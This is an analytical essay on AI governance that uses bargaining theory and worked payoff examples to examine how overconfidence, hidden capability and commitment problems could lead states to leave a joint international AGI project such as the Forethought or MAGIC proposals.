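# Overconfidence and hidden AI capability as reasons for states to leave a joint AI project

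## What a state weighs when it considers leaving a joint AI project

A joint AI project is a programme in which several states pool money, computer chips and researchers to develop advanced AI and share the result. Writers on AI governance have proposed such projects since at least 2023, usually as a way out of a race between national programmes. They mostly use "advanced AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do, or a superintelligence that far surpasses people.

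The members of a joint AI project would remain sovereign, so no higher authority could hold them to the agreement. Any member could leave to develop advanced AI alone. How attractive leaving looks depends on how likely the state thinks it is to win by itself. That belief can be badly wrong, because states and companies keep most of the relevant facts secret.

### Proposals for a joint project

The proposals differ considerably in what the states would own together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes one highly secure facility with a world monopoly on advanced AI. Its signatories would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and would distribute the benefits equitably among themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a looser idea, a "CERN for AI", named after the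 European particle-physics laboratory. This would be a publicly funded megaproject that could halt before its next phase if a member raised a serious safety concern. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of a CERN for AI and notes that opinions on its form and purpose have varied.

The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note whose author expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, with the rest reserved for later investors and for countries that agree not to compete. Members would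 stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* offers Intelsat as proof that a multilateral project can build this kind of technology.

Many of the mechanisms in the Forethought plan are meant to stop the strongest member from taking the jointly built AI for itself. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If it is technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock it. Under the plan, the weaker members could also threaten to build a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI".

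Public sources show no project of this kind as of the end of October 2026. The closest thing to one is a grant of up to C$300 million that Canada and Germany committed in September to LawZero (2026), a non-profit laboratory in Montréal that is developing a safer type of AI and guardrails for existing systems. Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost a trillion US dollars by the end of the decade, so the grant is less than a thousandth of what a serious contender might spend. The two existing blocs have other purposes. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* describes the American-led Pax Silica as a supply-chain group and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation as a forum for standards. About 400 scientists called for an international body on 13 October, but its role would be oversight and incident reporting, according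 to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

Interest in building AI jointly has grown. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) lists pooled frontier models among the strategies under discussion. But no state has yet had to decide whether to leave such a project, so claims about how a state would decide rest on theory, comparison with other joint ventures, and what people can measure about present AI.

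### The prize and the exit condition

People who argue for racing usually assume that the first state to reach sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive advantage and the rest get little or nothing. President Trump put it as "whoever wins AI, wins". Katzke and Futerman (2024), who argue against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, say that for this to be true, AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability and undermine nuclear deterrence. If the gains were gradual, rivals could keep pace. The political scientist James Fearon, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disputes that AI would undermine nuclear deterrence. He argues that a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would remain unreliable because nobody could test it realistically and the defender could use decoys and isolated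 networks. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that a state would need its own frontier AI if the lead were decisive. He counts himself among those who have questioned whether it would be, since fast followers may do well enough, but he finds that the evidence increasingly suggests it would.

The form of the exit decision comes from the economics of treaties. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, call an agreement internally stable if no member can improve its payoff by leaving. In a climate treaty the state that leaves still enjoys the cleaner air for which the others pay. A state that leaves an AI project has no such free ride if the winner takes all, because it must win the race or get nothing. Its payoff therefore turns on its solo odds, the probability that it would win the race if it left. It leaves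 when

solo odds × prize − cost of going alone > its share of the joint project.

The cost includes duplicate data centres, the loss of the partners' chips and researchers, and any penalty that the partners impose.

Suppose that the project and the prize are each worth 100, that going alone costs 15, and that two members each hold a fixed share of 50, meaning a portion of the benefits that is set in advance and does not change when beliefs change. Leaving is then worthwhile only if a member's solo odds exceed 65%, since 65 − 15 equals its share of 50. A member with true odds of 50% expects 50 − 15 = 35 alone and should stay. If it believes its odds are 70%, it expects 55 and leaves, giving up 50 for something worth 35 and losing 15 in true expected value. The other member must then go alone as well. If it bears the same cost, it also drops to 35, and the two states together lose 30.

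How far a state must overestimate its odds before it leaves depends on its true odds. At true odds of 60%, an overestimate of just over five points is enough, and the state loses 5 by leaving. At true odds of 40%, the overestimate must be more than 25 points, and the state loses 25. A small error therefore makes a state leave only when leaving was nearly the right choice, so the state loses little.

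The solo odds a member needs before it gains by leaving rise with its share of the project and with the cost of going alone. An American share of 52, as in the Forethought plan, would put the threshold at 67% if everything else in the example stayed the same. The eight other founders would hold just under 2 each on average, so at the same cost of 15 their threshold would be about 17%. Few of them could plausibly claim even those odds, and the cost would be far above 15 for a country without its own frontier developers. Grabisch and colleagues find, in their climate example, that a charge for leaving can enlarge the stable coalition. In the AI example, a cost of 30 would keep even the member that believes its solo odds are 70%, since it would then expect only 40 from leaving. Kill switches and divided model weights raise the cost of leaving by making it harder for a departing state to take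 anything useful with it.

### What the example leaves out

The example's largest omission is accident risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models a race to superintelligence in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the joint project avoids that risk and a catastrophe destroys only the prize, the member that believes its odds are 70% now expects 0.85 × 70 − 15 = 44.5 from leaving. That is less than the 50 it expects from staying, so it stays. The threshold for leaving rises from 65% to about 76%, and would rise further if a catastrophe destroyed more than the prize. But Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public cost that falls on the rival as much as on the developer, and a departing state may leave other countries' losses out of its calculation. Katzke and Futerman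 add the danger of war, since a nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres of a state that seemed about to win.

The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows the second country a positive payoff from adopting what the first has built. If the winner took 80 and the loser 20, leaving would be worthwhile only for a member whose odds of winning alone were above 75%. A member that put its odds at 70% would expect 62 − 15 = 47 from leaving, and would stay. The case for leaving therefore depends heavily on the winner-take-all assumption, which makes each extra point of believed odds worth more and so makes false beliefs about winning more harmful.

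The example makes three other simplifications that matter less to its logic but would matter to a government. First, it ignores caution about risk. Staying guarantees a share of 50, while leaving yields either 85 or −15, so a cautious state would want more than a 65% chance of the better outcome before it left. Second, the example has no third competitor. If there were a strong rival outside the project, two members that split up could both lose. Third, the shares are fixed, although partners who feared an exit might offer more to the member considering it.

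### What states cannot see

Abraham and colleagues assume that all countries have the same information. This is the assumption least likely to hold for a state that is considering leaving. The state's chance of succeeding alone depends on how its capability compares with everyone else's, but it can inspect only its own. Private information is what a state knows about its own capability that others cannot observe. In AI, it mainly concerns compute, algorithms and model performance.

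Compute is the stock of specialised chips and the data centres that run them. It limits how large a system a state can train and how many experiments its researchers can run. Hausenloy and colleagues favour compute as a basis for regulation because chips are physical and comparatively easy to detect. But an outsider who knew a rival's total compute would not know how much of it the rival had set aside for one large training run.

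Training methods determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. A state with half as many chips as its rival can match it if its methods are twice as efficient. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that such gains could weaken the link between compute and capability on which their proposal relies. A better method may exist only in a company's code and in the heads of a few employees, so a rival that counts chips can miss it.

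Model performance, meaning what the best systems can do, comes closest to showing where a state stands in the race. But rivals can test only the systems that a developer releases, and a government can block access to those too. Winter-Levy recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to end all foreign access to its models Mythos and Fable and barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions.

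A mistake about any of these affects a state's estimate of its odds of winning alone, but the size of the effect varies. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader's chance of winning grows with the capability gap, and more sharply when there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Overlooking one efficient algorithm could move a state's estimate from 50% to 70% if a slight lead nearly decides the race, but would barely change it if luck plays a large part.

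A joint project would remove only part of this secrecy. The partners would see the project's own chips and models, but not necessarily chips that a member had held back or methods that its companies had kept to themselves. The Forethought plan would contract development to firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a government close to the chosen firm could easily learn more than its partners did.

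### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose a state leaves because it estimates its chance of succeeding alone at 70%, when the true figure is 50%. Its analysts may have weighed the available evidence properly and still been wrong because a rival had concealed an efficient training method. In that case, better information would have kept the state in the project.

An overconfident state thinks it is more likely to succeed alone than its own evidence suggests. For example, its analysts' evidence might support a 50% chance of success while its leaders believe the chance is 70%. More information may not help much, because the leaders misjudge the evidence they already have.

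The remaining members can also be the ones who are mistaken. Suppose the departing state knows from private information that its true odds are 75%. It expects to get 60 alone, so it is right to leave. Its partners put its odds at 50%, so they thought half of the benefits was a generous share and attribute its departure to arrogance.

An outside observer could not distinguish the three cases, even after seeing who won the race. A state with a true 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten, and a state that greatly overestimated its chances may win. To judge whether an exit was overconfident, the observer would need to know what evidence the leaders had when they decided. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the related point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of its actual state.

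There is dispute over how secrecy affects what states expect to gain by leaving. It may break projects up, because members with different private information can each expect more from going alone than any division of the benefits would give them. Or states may allow for one another's secrets well enough to avoid false beliefs, in which case secrecy does harm by hiding breaches of the agreement. Leaders may overrate their chances whatever they are told, so more openness would change little. Or secrecy may hold the project together, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead has reason to prefer a certain share to a gamble.

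## The view that hidden capability breaks projects up

The idea that secrecy breaks up joint projects comes from the study of war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". In a negotiation, a state will not accept less than it expects to gain by fighting. If both sides expect to win, their demands add up to more than there is to divide, and the talks fail. In a joint AI project, going alone would take the place of fighting.

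Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found a gap in this account. War is costly, so two states that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree to it without fighting. In his example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. But if each player is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

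Fearon then asked how two rational states could both expect to win. He made the standard assumption that rational people with the same information reach the same beliefs, so the states must have different information. Both might also expect to win because their leaders are swayed by nationalism, or because their analysts interpret the same complicated evidence differently, but he did not consider either fully rational.

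Private information alone is not enough to explain a war. Each state should realise that its estimate leaves out whatever the other side knows. Both would gain by sharing what they know, because a shared estimate would reveal a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon concluded that the cause of war must be whatever stops them from sharing. He found that bargaining itself gives states a reason to mislead, because a state that seems stronger gets better terms. Together, private information and this incentive can prevent a deal that everyone would prefer.

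### From war to exit

Blainey and Fearon were writing about war, so applying their argument to a joint project is an inference. It rests on two similarities. Going alone, like war, is a gamble that wastes something no matter who wins, and in both cases no higher authority can make states keep to a bargain.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, not to the breakup of a joint project. It gives more weight to Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep it later, even if everyone's capability is known. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, instead gives more weight to hidden information. He argues that if a settlement can eventually end a war over commitments, states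 that foresaw it would agree to it before fighting.

Some differences between going to war and leaving a project suggest that hidden capability would do less harm in a joint project. Partners can see the project's chips and models, while enemies see little of each other's forces. Partners also deal with each other repeatedly, and Fearon notes that this can let a state build a reputation that makes its claims credible. A member that leaves might also return before it has spent much. But leaving a project kills nobody, so a government may risk it more readily than it would risk a war.

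### When no division satisfies both members

The earlier example gave each member a fixed share of 50. Suppose instead that members can renegotiate their shares when their beliefs change. A member that puts its solo odds at 70% still needs 55 to stay, and one that puts them at 50% needs 35. Together they need 90 of the 100 available, so any share between 55 and 65 for the more confident member keeps both in the project. With fixed equal shares, the more confident member would have left.

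If both members put their odds at 70%, each needs 55 and together they need 110, so no division of the joint benefits satisfies both. This is mutual optimism, in which both members rate their chances so highly that the joint benefits cannot cover what they expect from going alone.

Each member needs its believed odds minus 15, so the two demands fit into 100 only if

first member's believed odds + second member's believed odds ≤ 130%.

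Accurate odds would add up to 100%, since only one of the two can win. The other 30 points come from what each member loses by going alone, which is 15. If that loss doubled, the project could survive beliefs that add up to 160%. Accident risk also raises the limit, from 130% to about 153% with the 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume, provided that both members take the risk into account.

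Two members can each put their own chance of winning the race at 70% without being overconfident. Suppose each has an even chance of having secretly discovered a much better training method. A member with the method beats a member without it 90% of the time, and otherwise the race is even. A member that has made the discovery doesn't know whether its partner has too, so it should put its chance of winning halfway between 50% and 90%, at 70%. If both have made the discovery, both believe 70%, although the true chance is 50% each. If each could credibly tell the other about its discovery, each would need only 35 to stay, and the project would survive easily.

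### An offer that a strong member refuses

Slantchev and Tarar (2011) point out in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that optimism explains only why states are unwilling to offer each other better terms. A full explanation must also include what the states do next and why that ends in war. They use a model in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a rival whose strength it does not know.

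Their model fits a joint project whose shares have lapsed and are up for renewal. (If an old share of 50 were still in force, a weak member could keep it, and the others could not offer less.) Suppose one member is either strong, with a true 70% chance of winning alone, or weak, with a 40% chance, and only it knows which. The others act as a single bloc and would race against this member if it left, at a cost of 15 to each side. A strong member therefore refuses any share below 55 (70 − 15), while a weak one accepts 25 (40 − 15).

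If the others offer 55, the member accepts whether it is strong or weak, and they keep 45 for certain. If they offer 25, a weak member accepts and they keep 75. But a strong member leaves, and the others then have a 30% chance of winning, which is worth 30 − 15 = 15 to them. If q is the probability they assign to the member being strong, the low offer is worth

75 × (1 − q) + 15 × q = 75 − 60q.

This equals the certain 45 when q is 50%. Slantchev and Tarar give the general formula for this threshold, which they call k:

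k = (strong odds − weak odds) ÷ (strong odds − weak odds + both sides' costs) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.3) = 50%.

The others make the low offer whenever q is at or below k, though at exactly 50% they are indifferent. If they think there is a 30% chance that the member is strong, the low offer is worth 57 on average, which is more than the certain 45. In return, they accept a 30% risk of breaking up the project, because a strong member leaves when it gets the low offer.

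That member is right about its own capability, but the others have misjudged it and bear the whole loss. They now expect 15, when they could have kept 45. The low offer was still the better choice given what they knew.

Hidden capability can break up a project that counts as safe under the 130% rule. If the others see a 30% chance that the member is strong, they put its odds at 49% on average and their own at 51%. The member puts its own odds at 70%, so the two sides' beliefs add up to only 121%. A split of 55 for the member and 45 for the others would satisfy both sides, but the others pass it up in the hope of keeping 75, and the project breaks up. Slantchev and Tarar call both sides optimistic in this situation, which is a weaker condition than the mutual optimism defined above.

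The danger depends on decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in capability raises the probability of winning. If the hidden advantage raised the member's chance of winning from 25% to 85%, k would be 67%, and the others would make the low offer even when they thought the member was probably strong. If it raised that chance only from 53% to 57%, k would be 12%. A higher cost of going alone also lowers k. In the original example, raising the cost to 30 for each side lowers k from 50% to 33%.

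The example gives the others only one chance to make an offer. After a refusal, they know that the member is strong, and they would gladly raise the offer to 55. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay have used this point to argue against the idea that mutual optimism causes war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the side making the offer learns less from a refusal when there are more than two possible levels of strength. In their example, a rival's chance of winning may be 25%, 50% or 75%, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 10. The uninformed side can reasonably offer 15 first. If the rival refuses, the uninformed side may still think the middle level likely enough to offer 40 next, which the strongest rival would also refuse because it needs 65. Later offers could reach 65, but only if the rival is willing to wait.

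### Why talk does not cure the problem

The strong member can't convince the others that it is strong just by saying so. If they believed such a statement and offered 55, a weak member would make the same statement and collect 55 when it would have settled for 25. The others know this, so they learn nothing from it. Fearon proves a version of this for states in a crisis. If a state loses nothing by making a statement, the other side will make the same demand whatever the first state says, unless it picks among demands at random.

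He gives an example from July 1914. The German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and three days later Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin because the Germans knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. They doubted Russia's willingness to fight, but a claim about capability invites the same suspicion.

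A state's claim to be strong is more credible if a weak state would lose too much by making it. Gartzke compares this to poker, where players tell a bluff from a good hand by forcing each other to bet money. A member of an AI project might start building its own data centres to show that it could manage alone. That would also make leaving easier, just as mobilising troops makes a war more likely. In the renewal example, a strong member would have no reason to pay for such proof, because it gets 55 whether it stays on the better terms or leaves.

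A member may also want to look weaker than it is. If the project sets contributions according to ability, a member with many chips will gain by hiding some of them. Proving its strength can also show the others how to match it. Suppose a member's odds of 70% depend on a secret training method. If the others could copy the method once they had seen it, the member's odds might fall to 50%, and the lowest share it could credibly insist on would drop from 55 to 35. Partners therefore cannot correct for dishonesty by discounting every claim, because some members may be understating their strength.

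These are inferences from Fearon's general point that a state conceals capabilities when revealing them would make it vulnerable. His historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own largely untested army. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because it thought Japan was weaker and would back down.

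Japan was willing to compromise, but it could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their troops, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. The case is an imperfect test of the theory, since many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, suggests that the army's deliberate secrecy may have contributed to that contempt. Fearon was cautious about the general claim, writing in 1995 that nobody had yet worked out the theory of how concealment leads to disagreements about relative power.

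Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that leaders and soldiers have often found ways to prove their capabilities without losing much by it. In 1887, during negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. But a training method, unlike a treaty of alliance, may lose its value once a rival knows it. Lindsey's objection is therefore stronger for chips, which a member could let its partners count, than for algorithms. A test that proved what a system could do without revealing how it worked would avoid much of the problem.

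### Secrecy as a choice

The states discussed so far had secrets from the start. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models how states come to have them. Two states begin with no private information. Each invests in military capacity and then bargains, and if the bargaining fails they go to war. In a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about exactly how much capacity it has built, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori use this result to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and why they so often disagree about the balance of capabilities.

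A similar incentive could arise in a joint AI project. Suppose a member can become strong by secretly building data centres at a cost of 10. If its partners were sure it had built them, they would offer it 55 at the next renewal, so the member could save the 10 by not building and still get the 55. If they were sure it had not built them, they would offer 25, and the member would gain by building in secret and leaving, which would be worth 55 − 10 = 45. The partners therefore cannot stay sure either way, because each belief gives the member a reason to do the opposite of what they expect. Even if the members shared all their information when they founded the project, this would solve the problem only for a while, unless the partners could keep watching what each member built.

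### Terms that no member would refuse

In the renewal example, one side makes a single offer, and a better bargaining procedure might save the project. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, investigate this using mechanism design, a branch of economic theory that can show what all possible procedures have in common. They assume that any agreement is voluntary, so a state can always reject a settlement worse than what it expects from war.

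Fey and Ramsay find that when states are uncertain about each other's strength, no form of negotiation, mediation or arbitration can guarantee peace unless the two sides' combined costs of war reach a critical value. To find that value, one takes the strongest version of each state that its rival thinks possible, adds the chances of winning that these two versions would honestly give themselves, and subtracts 100%.

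In the example of the secret training method, a member that has made the discovery honestly puts its odds at 70%. The critical value is therefore 70% + 70% − 100% = 40% of the prize. The combined cost of going alone is 30%, so no procedure can rule out a break-up. This applies the 130% rule to the most confident beliefs the two members could honestly hold.

A cleverer procedure cannot guarantee that the project stays together. Suppose one did. If members that declared themselves strong received larger shares, weak members would also declare themselves strong, since they would risk nothing by doing so. The procedure must therefore give a member the same expected share whether it is strong or weak, and that share must be at least the 55 that a strong member requires. Two such shares come to 110, which is more than the project is worth.

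Fey and Ramsay show that an outside subsidy could close such a gap. In this example, an international organisation or a powerful third country would have to add 10. The project would need no subsidy if pooling its members' chips and researchers made it worth 110. The example may therefore be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the joint project is worth no more than the prize for winning alone.

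In the renewal example, only one side's strength is hidden, so the combined costs are high enough to allow a deal that nobody would refuse, with 55 for the member and 45 for the others. But the others may still offer the member only 25, because they expect to gain more on average by gambling that it is weak. A charter that fixed the member's renewal share at 55 would prevent this gamble, but the others would have to agree to it in advance and would give up more than necessary whenever the member was weak.

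Fey and Ramsay also find that uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with than uncertainty about costs. If two members knew that their solo odds were 50% each and were unsure only about each other's costs of going alone, equal shares would always keep both in the project. Each would receive 50, and going alone would be worth less than 50 to any member for whom it had a cost. The main secrets in AI bear directly on who would win, so a joint AI project would face the harder kind of uncertainty.

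### Evidence from arms races

These models show that hidden capability can break up a project of rational members, but not how often it would. Gartzke explains why the theory is also hard to test on individual cases. If a war happens because neither side could tell what the other would accept, an analyst with no better information could not have predicted it either. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The same would apply to a single exit from a joint project. A researcher could still check whether exits were more common where members knew less about each other, but would need many projects to compare.

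*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) made a comparison of this sort for arms races and found them most likely where the stakes were salient and uncertainty was high, as in territorial rivalries or the early tenure of a new leader. Going alone in AI is more like an arms race than a war, because each state builds by itself and spends resources that an agreement could have saved, so the finding gives the view some indirect support. But the states in an arms race usually have no joint programme to leave, and a new leader may change a country's aims as well as what its rivals know about it.

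## The view that secrecy matters for detection, not for false beliefs

The argument of the last section depends on members staying overconfident until the project breaks up. Some game theorists doubt that rational governments would. A government that sees a rival ready to compete should consider what the rival might know and become less confident itself. If governments reason this way, secrecy does little harm through false beliefs. Secrecy could still break up a joint project by letting a member cheat on the agreement and build a lead before its partners noticed.

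### When both sides must agree to fight

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use a dice game to argue against false hopes as a cause of war. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, a tie pays nothing, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

A 4 is more likely to beat a random roll than to lose to it, but Bob will agree to play only if his own roll is good. If he plays only with a 4 or more, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should decline. Bob reasons the same way about his own 4. That leaves fives and sixes, and against those a 5 can at best tie. Once only sixes play, every game is a tie and both players lose the fee, so nobody plays.

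Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for two states in a crisis. The states begin with a common prior, meaning they agree on how likely each possible situation is, and differ only in what each has learned since. Either state can choose a negotiated settlement, so war happens only if both stand firm. The settlement's terms may reflect the true balance of power but do not depend on how the states behave in the crisis. Under these conditions, war never happens in equilibrium, where each state's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

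The proof also applies to a joint project that ends only if both members agree to end it. Suppose each member keeps a share of 50 if the project continues, and going alone reduces each member's payoff by 15, as before. Across all the situations in which both would agree to end the project, their true odds of winning add up to 100%, so together they can expect 100 − 30 = 70 from going alone, compared with 100 from staying. At least one member therefore does worse on average by agreeing, and it can work this out because it knows that the project ends only when its partner agrees too.

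By the same reasoning, a member with the secret training method in the earlier example should refuse to end the project. Each member had an even chance of having the method, and one that had it expected 55 from going alone, which seemed to give it reason to end the project. But its partner would agree only if the partner also had the method, and the race would then be even and worth 35 to each.

Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds if leaders sometimes ignore unpleasant news or fail to notice what the absence of a warning implies. But it can fail if the two sides start from different assumptions that don't come from private information. Two governments with AI programmes could easily do so, for instance if one thought compute would decide the race and the other thought algorithms would. Each could then see the other's confidence as a mistake and learn nothing from it.

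### Terms that one side can impose

Slantchev and Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay's model lets one state impose peace on an opponent that prefers war. They give an example in which two states have an even chance of winning and war costs each a quarter of the prize, so fighting is worth a quarter to each. The settlement gives one state four-fifths and the other one-fifth. The second state would rather fight, but the model lets the first impose the settlement. Neither state is uncertain about anything, so peace results from the rule that war requires both states' consent.

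This rule makes sense for trade, where the reasoning comes from. Economists had shown that two rational traders will not exchange a risky asset just because each believes it has the better information, since the other's eagerness to trade is a warning. A suspicious trader can decline and keep what it has, but a state facing a dissatisfied rival can avoid war only by offering terms that the rival likes at least as much as fighting.

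Slantchev and Tarar add that eagerness is harder to interpret in a crisis than in a trade, because a weak state may bluff to get better terms, while a trader with a poor asset gains nothing by pretending to want the trade. So when a member of a joint project threatens to leave, its partners should learn less from the threat than Alice learns from Bob's willingness to play.

Fey and Ramsay do not claim that their conditions hold in every crisis. They chose them to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and they give an example of another cause, which can be adapted to a joint project. If both members are willing to compromise, they split the 100 evenly. If only one holds out, it takes everything. If both hold out, they go alone and expect 35 each. Each member does better by holding out whatever its partner does, since it gets 100 instead of 50 if the partner compromises, and 35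 instead of nothing if the partner holds out. The project therefore breaks up even though neither member has a secret.

According to Slantchev and Tarar, the no-war result holds only if either side can impose the settlement and behaviour in the crisis cannot change its terms. Otherwise, sufficiently optimistic states may fight. A joint project of sovereign states would not meet the first condition, because any member could leave. If shares could be renegotiated, it would not meet the second either.

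### One confident member is enough

In a later working paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) let either side start a war alone, which fits exit from a joint project much better. They call a state optimistic if its private information makes war look better than the peaceful terms on offer. When those terms are fixed, every equilibrium they consider carries some risk of war if even one state might be optimistic. They also prove that war never requires mutual optimism, since any equilibrium with war includes situations where the states fight although at least one of them is not optimistic.

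In the example of the secret training method, the project's survival depends on the rule about consent. When ending the project required both members' consent, it always survived. If either member can leave when it likes, with the same members, secrets and fixed shares of 50, a member with the method leaves because it expects 55 from going alone. A member without the method stays because it expects at most 35 from leaving, the value of an even race. The project therefore survives only if neither member has the method, which happens one time in four.

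In two-thirds of these break-ups, only one member has the method, and the other believes its own odds are 30%. Blaming those break-ups on mutual optimism would be a mistake, which Fey and Ramsay compare to seeing two students in a lit office and concluding that it took both of them to turn on the light.

Hidden capability still does harm in this example, because two members that both have the method leave, although each would have stayed if it had known about the other's discovery. The 2007 theorem therefore gives little reassurance about a project that members can leave freely. It would apply more closely if a charter could require the partners' consent to leave, but a member might then have to accept a share worth less than leaving, like the state with one-fifth in Slantchev and Tarar's example.

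Renegotiable shares do not remove the danger. Fey and Ramsay also study a case in which one side makes a single offer and each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the losses from fighting are small enough, a strong state refuses every offer it receives, even from a weak one. The weak state could secure peace by offering more, but it expects to gain by gambling that the other state is weak too. In the training-method example, this would happen if going alone caused each member a loss of less than 10.

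Part of the dispute is over the definition of optimism. Slantchev and Tarar say that in their model, which the last section applied to the renewal of shares, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay reply that this is true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar call the side making the offer optimistic whenever its beliefs lead it to make the low offer. Neither pair disputes that such an offer can end in war.

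### What a partner reveals by staying

When either member can end a project, a member's choice matters only if its partner stays, so it should estimate its odds against the kind of partner that would stay. This is a strategic inference, meaning a conclusion about another state's capability drawn from its decision to stay, leave or refuse terms. Fey and Ramsay compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner should realise that everyone else thought the item was worth less.

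The inference can make a state leave even if it would stay based on its own information alone. Fey and Ramsay give an example about war that translates easily to a joint project. Two members hold fixed shares of 50, and going alone reduces each member's payoff by 10. Each member's own AI programme has a one-in-three chance of a serious flaw that only that member can see. A sound programme beats a flawed one 65% of the time, and otherwise the race is even. A member with a sound programme estimates a 55% chance of winning, so it expects 45 from leaving. On that estimate, it does better by keeping its share of 50. A member with a flawed programme expects even less from leaving.

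Now suppose that each member expects the other to leave if its programme is sound. A partner that stays must then have a flawed programme, so a member with a sound programme can expect 65 − 10 = 55 by leaving, which is more than its share. It leaves, just as its partner expected. A member with a flawed programme would face an even race against a partner that stays. It can expect only 40 by leaving, so it stays too. The project therefore survives only if both programmes are flawed, and it breaks up eight times in nine, although neither member began with odds good enough to justify leaving.

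The same example also has a peaceful equilibrium. If each member expects the other to stay whatever the condition of its programme, staying reveals nothing, the estimate remains at 55%, and both stay. The theory does not determine which expectation would take hold, but it shows that a project could be fragile even if every member, asked separately, would say it was better off inside.

Strategic inference can also restrain a confident state. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, a country may have poison gas, gas masks, or neither. A country with gas wins 90% of the time against an unprotected enemy but only 30% of the time against one with masks. A country with masks has a 57% chance of winning against an average opponent, so it starts out optimistic if the losses from war are small enough. But countries with gas attack whatever the country with masks does, so its decision matters only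 against countries without gas. It has an even chance of beating those, so it keeps the peace.

A real partner's decision to stay would reveal less than it does in these examples. A strong member might stay because it feared an accident in a race or because its chip supply depended on the others. In a project with many members, one exit would not necessarily end the project, so a member considering leaving could not assume that the project would continue only if all the others stayed.

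### When everyone knows the facts

Better information would prevent many of the break-ups described so far, but it would not solve a commitment problem, Fearon's other explanation for war. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large and rapid shifts in power create such problems. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use that strength to demand more, so its rival may prefer to fight while its own odds are still good.

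A joint AI project could produce such a shift by succeeding. Suppose that its data centres are in one member's territory, and that both members know the host's solo odds will rise from 50% to 90% after the first phase. At the next renewal of shares, the host could insist on at least 90 − 15 = 75, leaving at most 25 for its partner. The partner expects 35 if it leaves now. The host would do better to promise it 40 and keep 60, but nothing would make the host honour that promise after the first phase. So the partner leaves, and both expect 35.

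In this example, the host could keep its partner by giving it slightly more than 10 in advance. Powell's problem arises when the shift is so large or fast that no concession available today makes up for what the weaker side will lose later. The divided model weights and kill switches in the Forethought plan are a different remedy, which would limit how much the host gained from having the machines on its soil.

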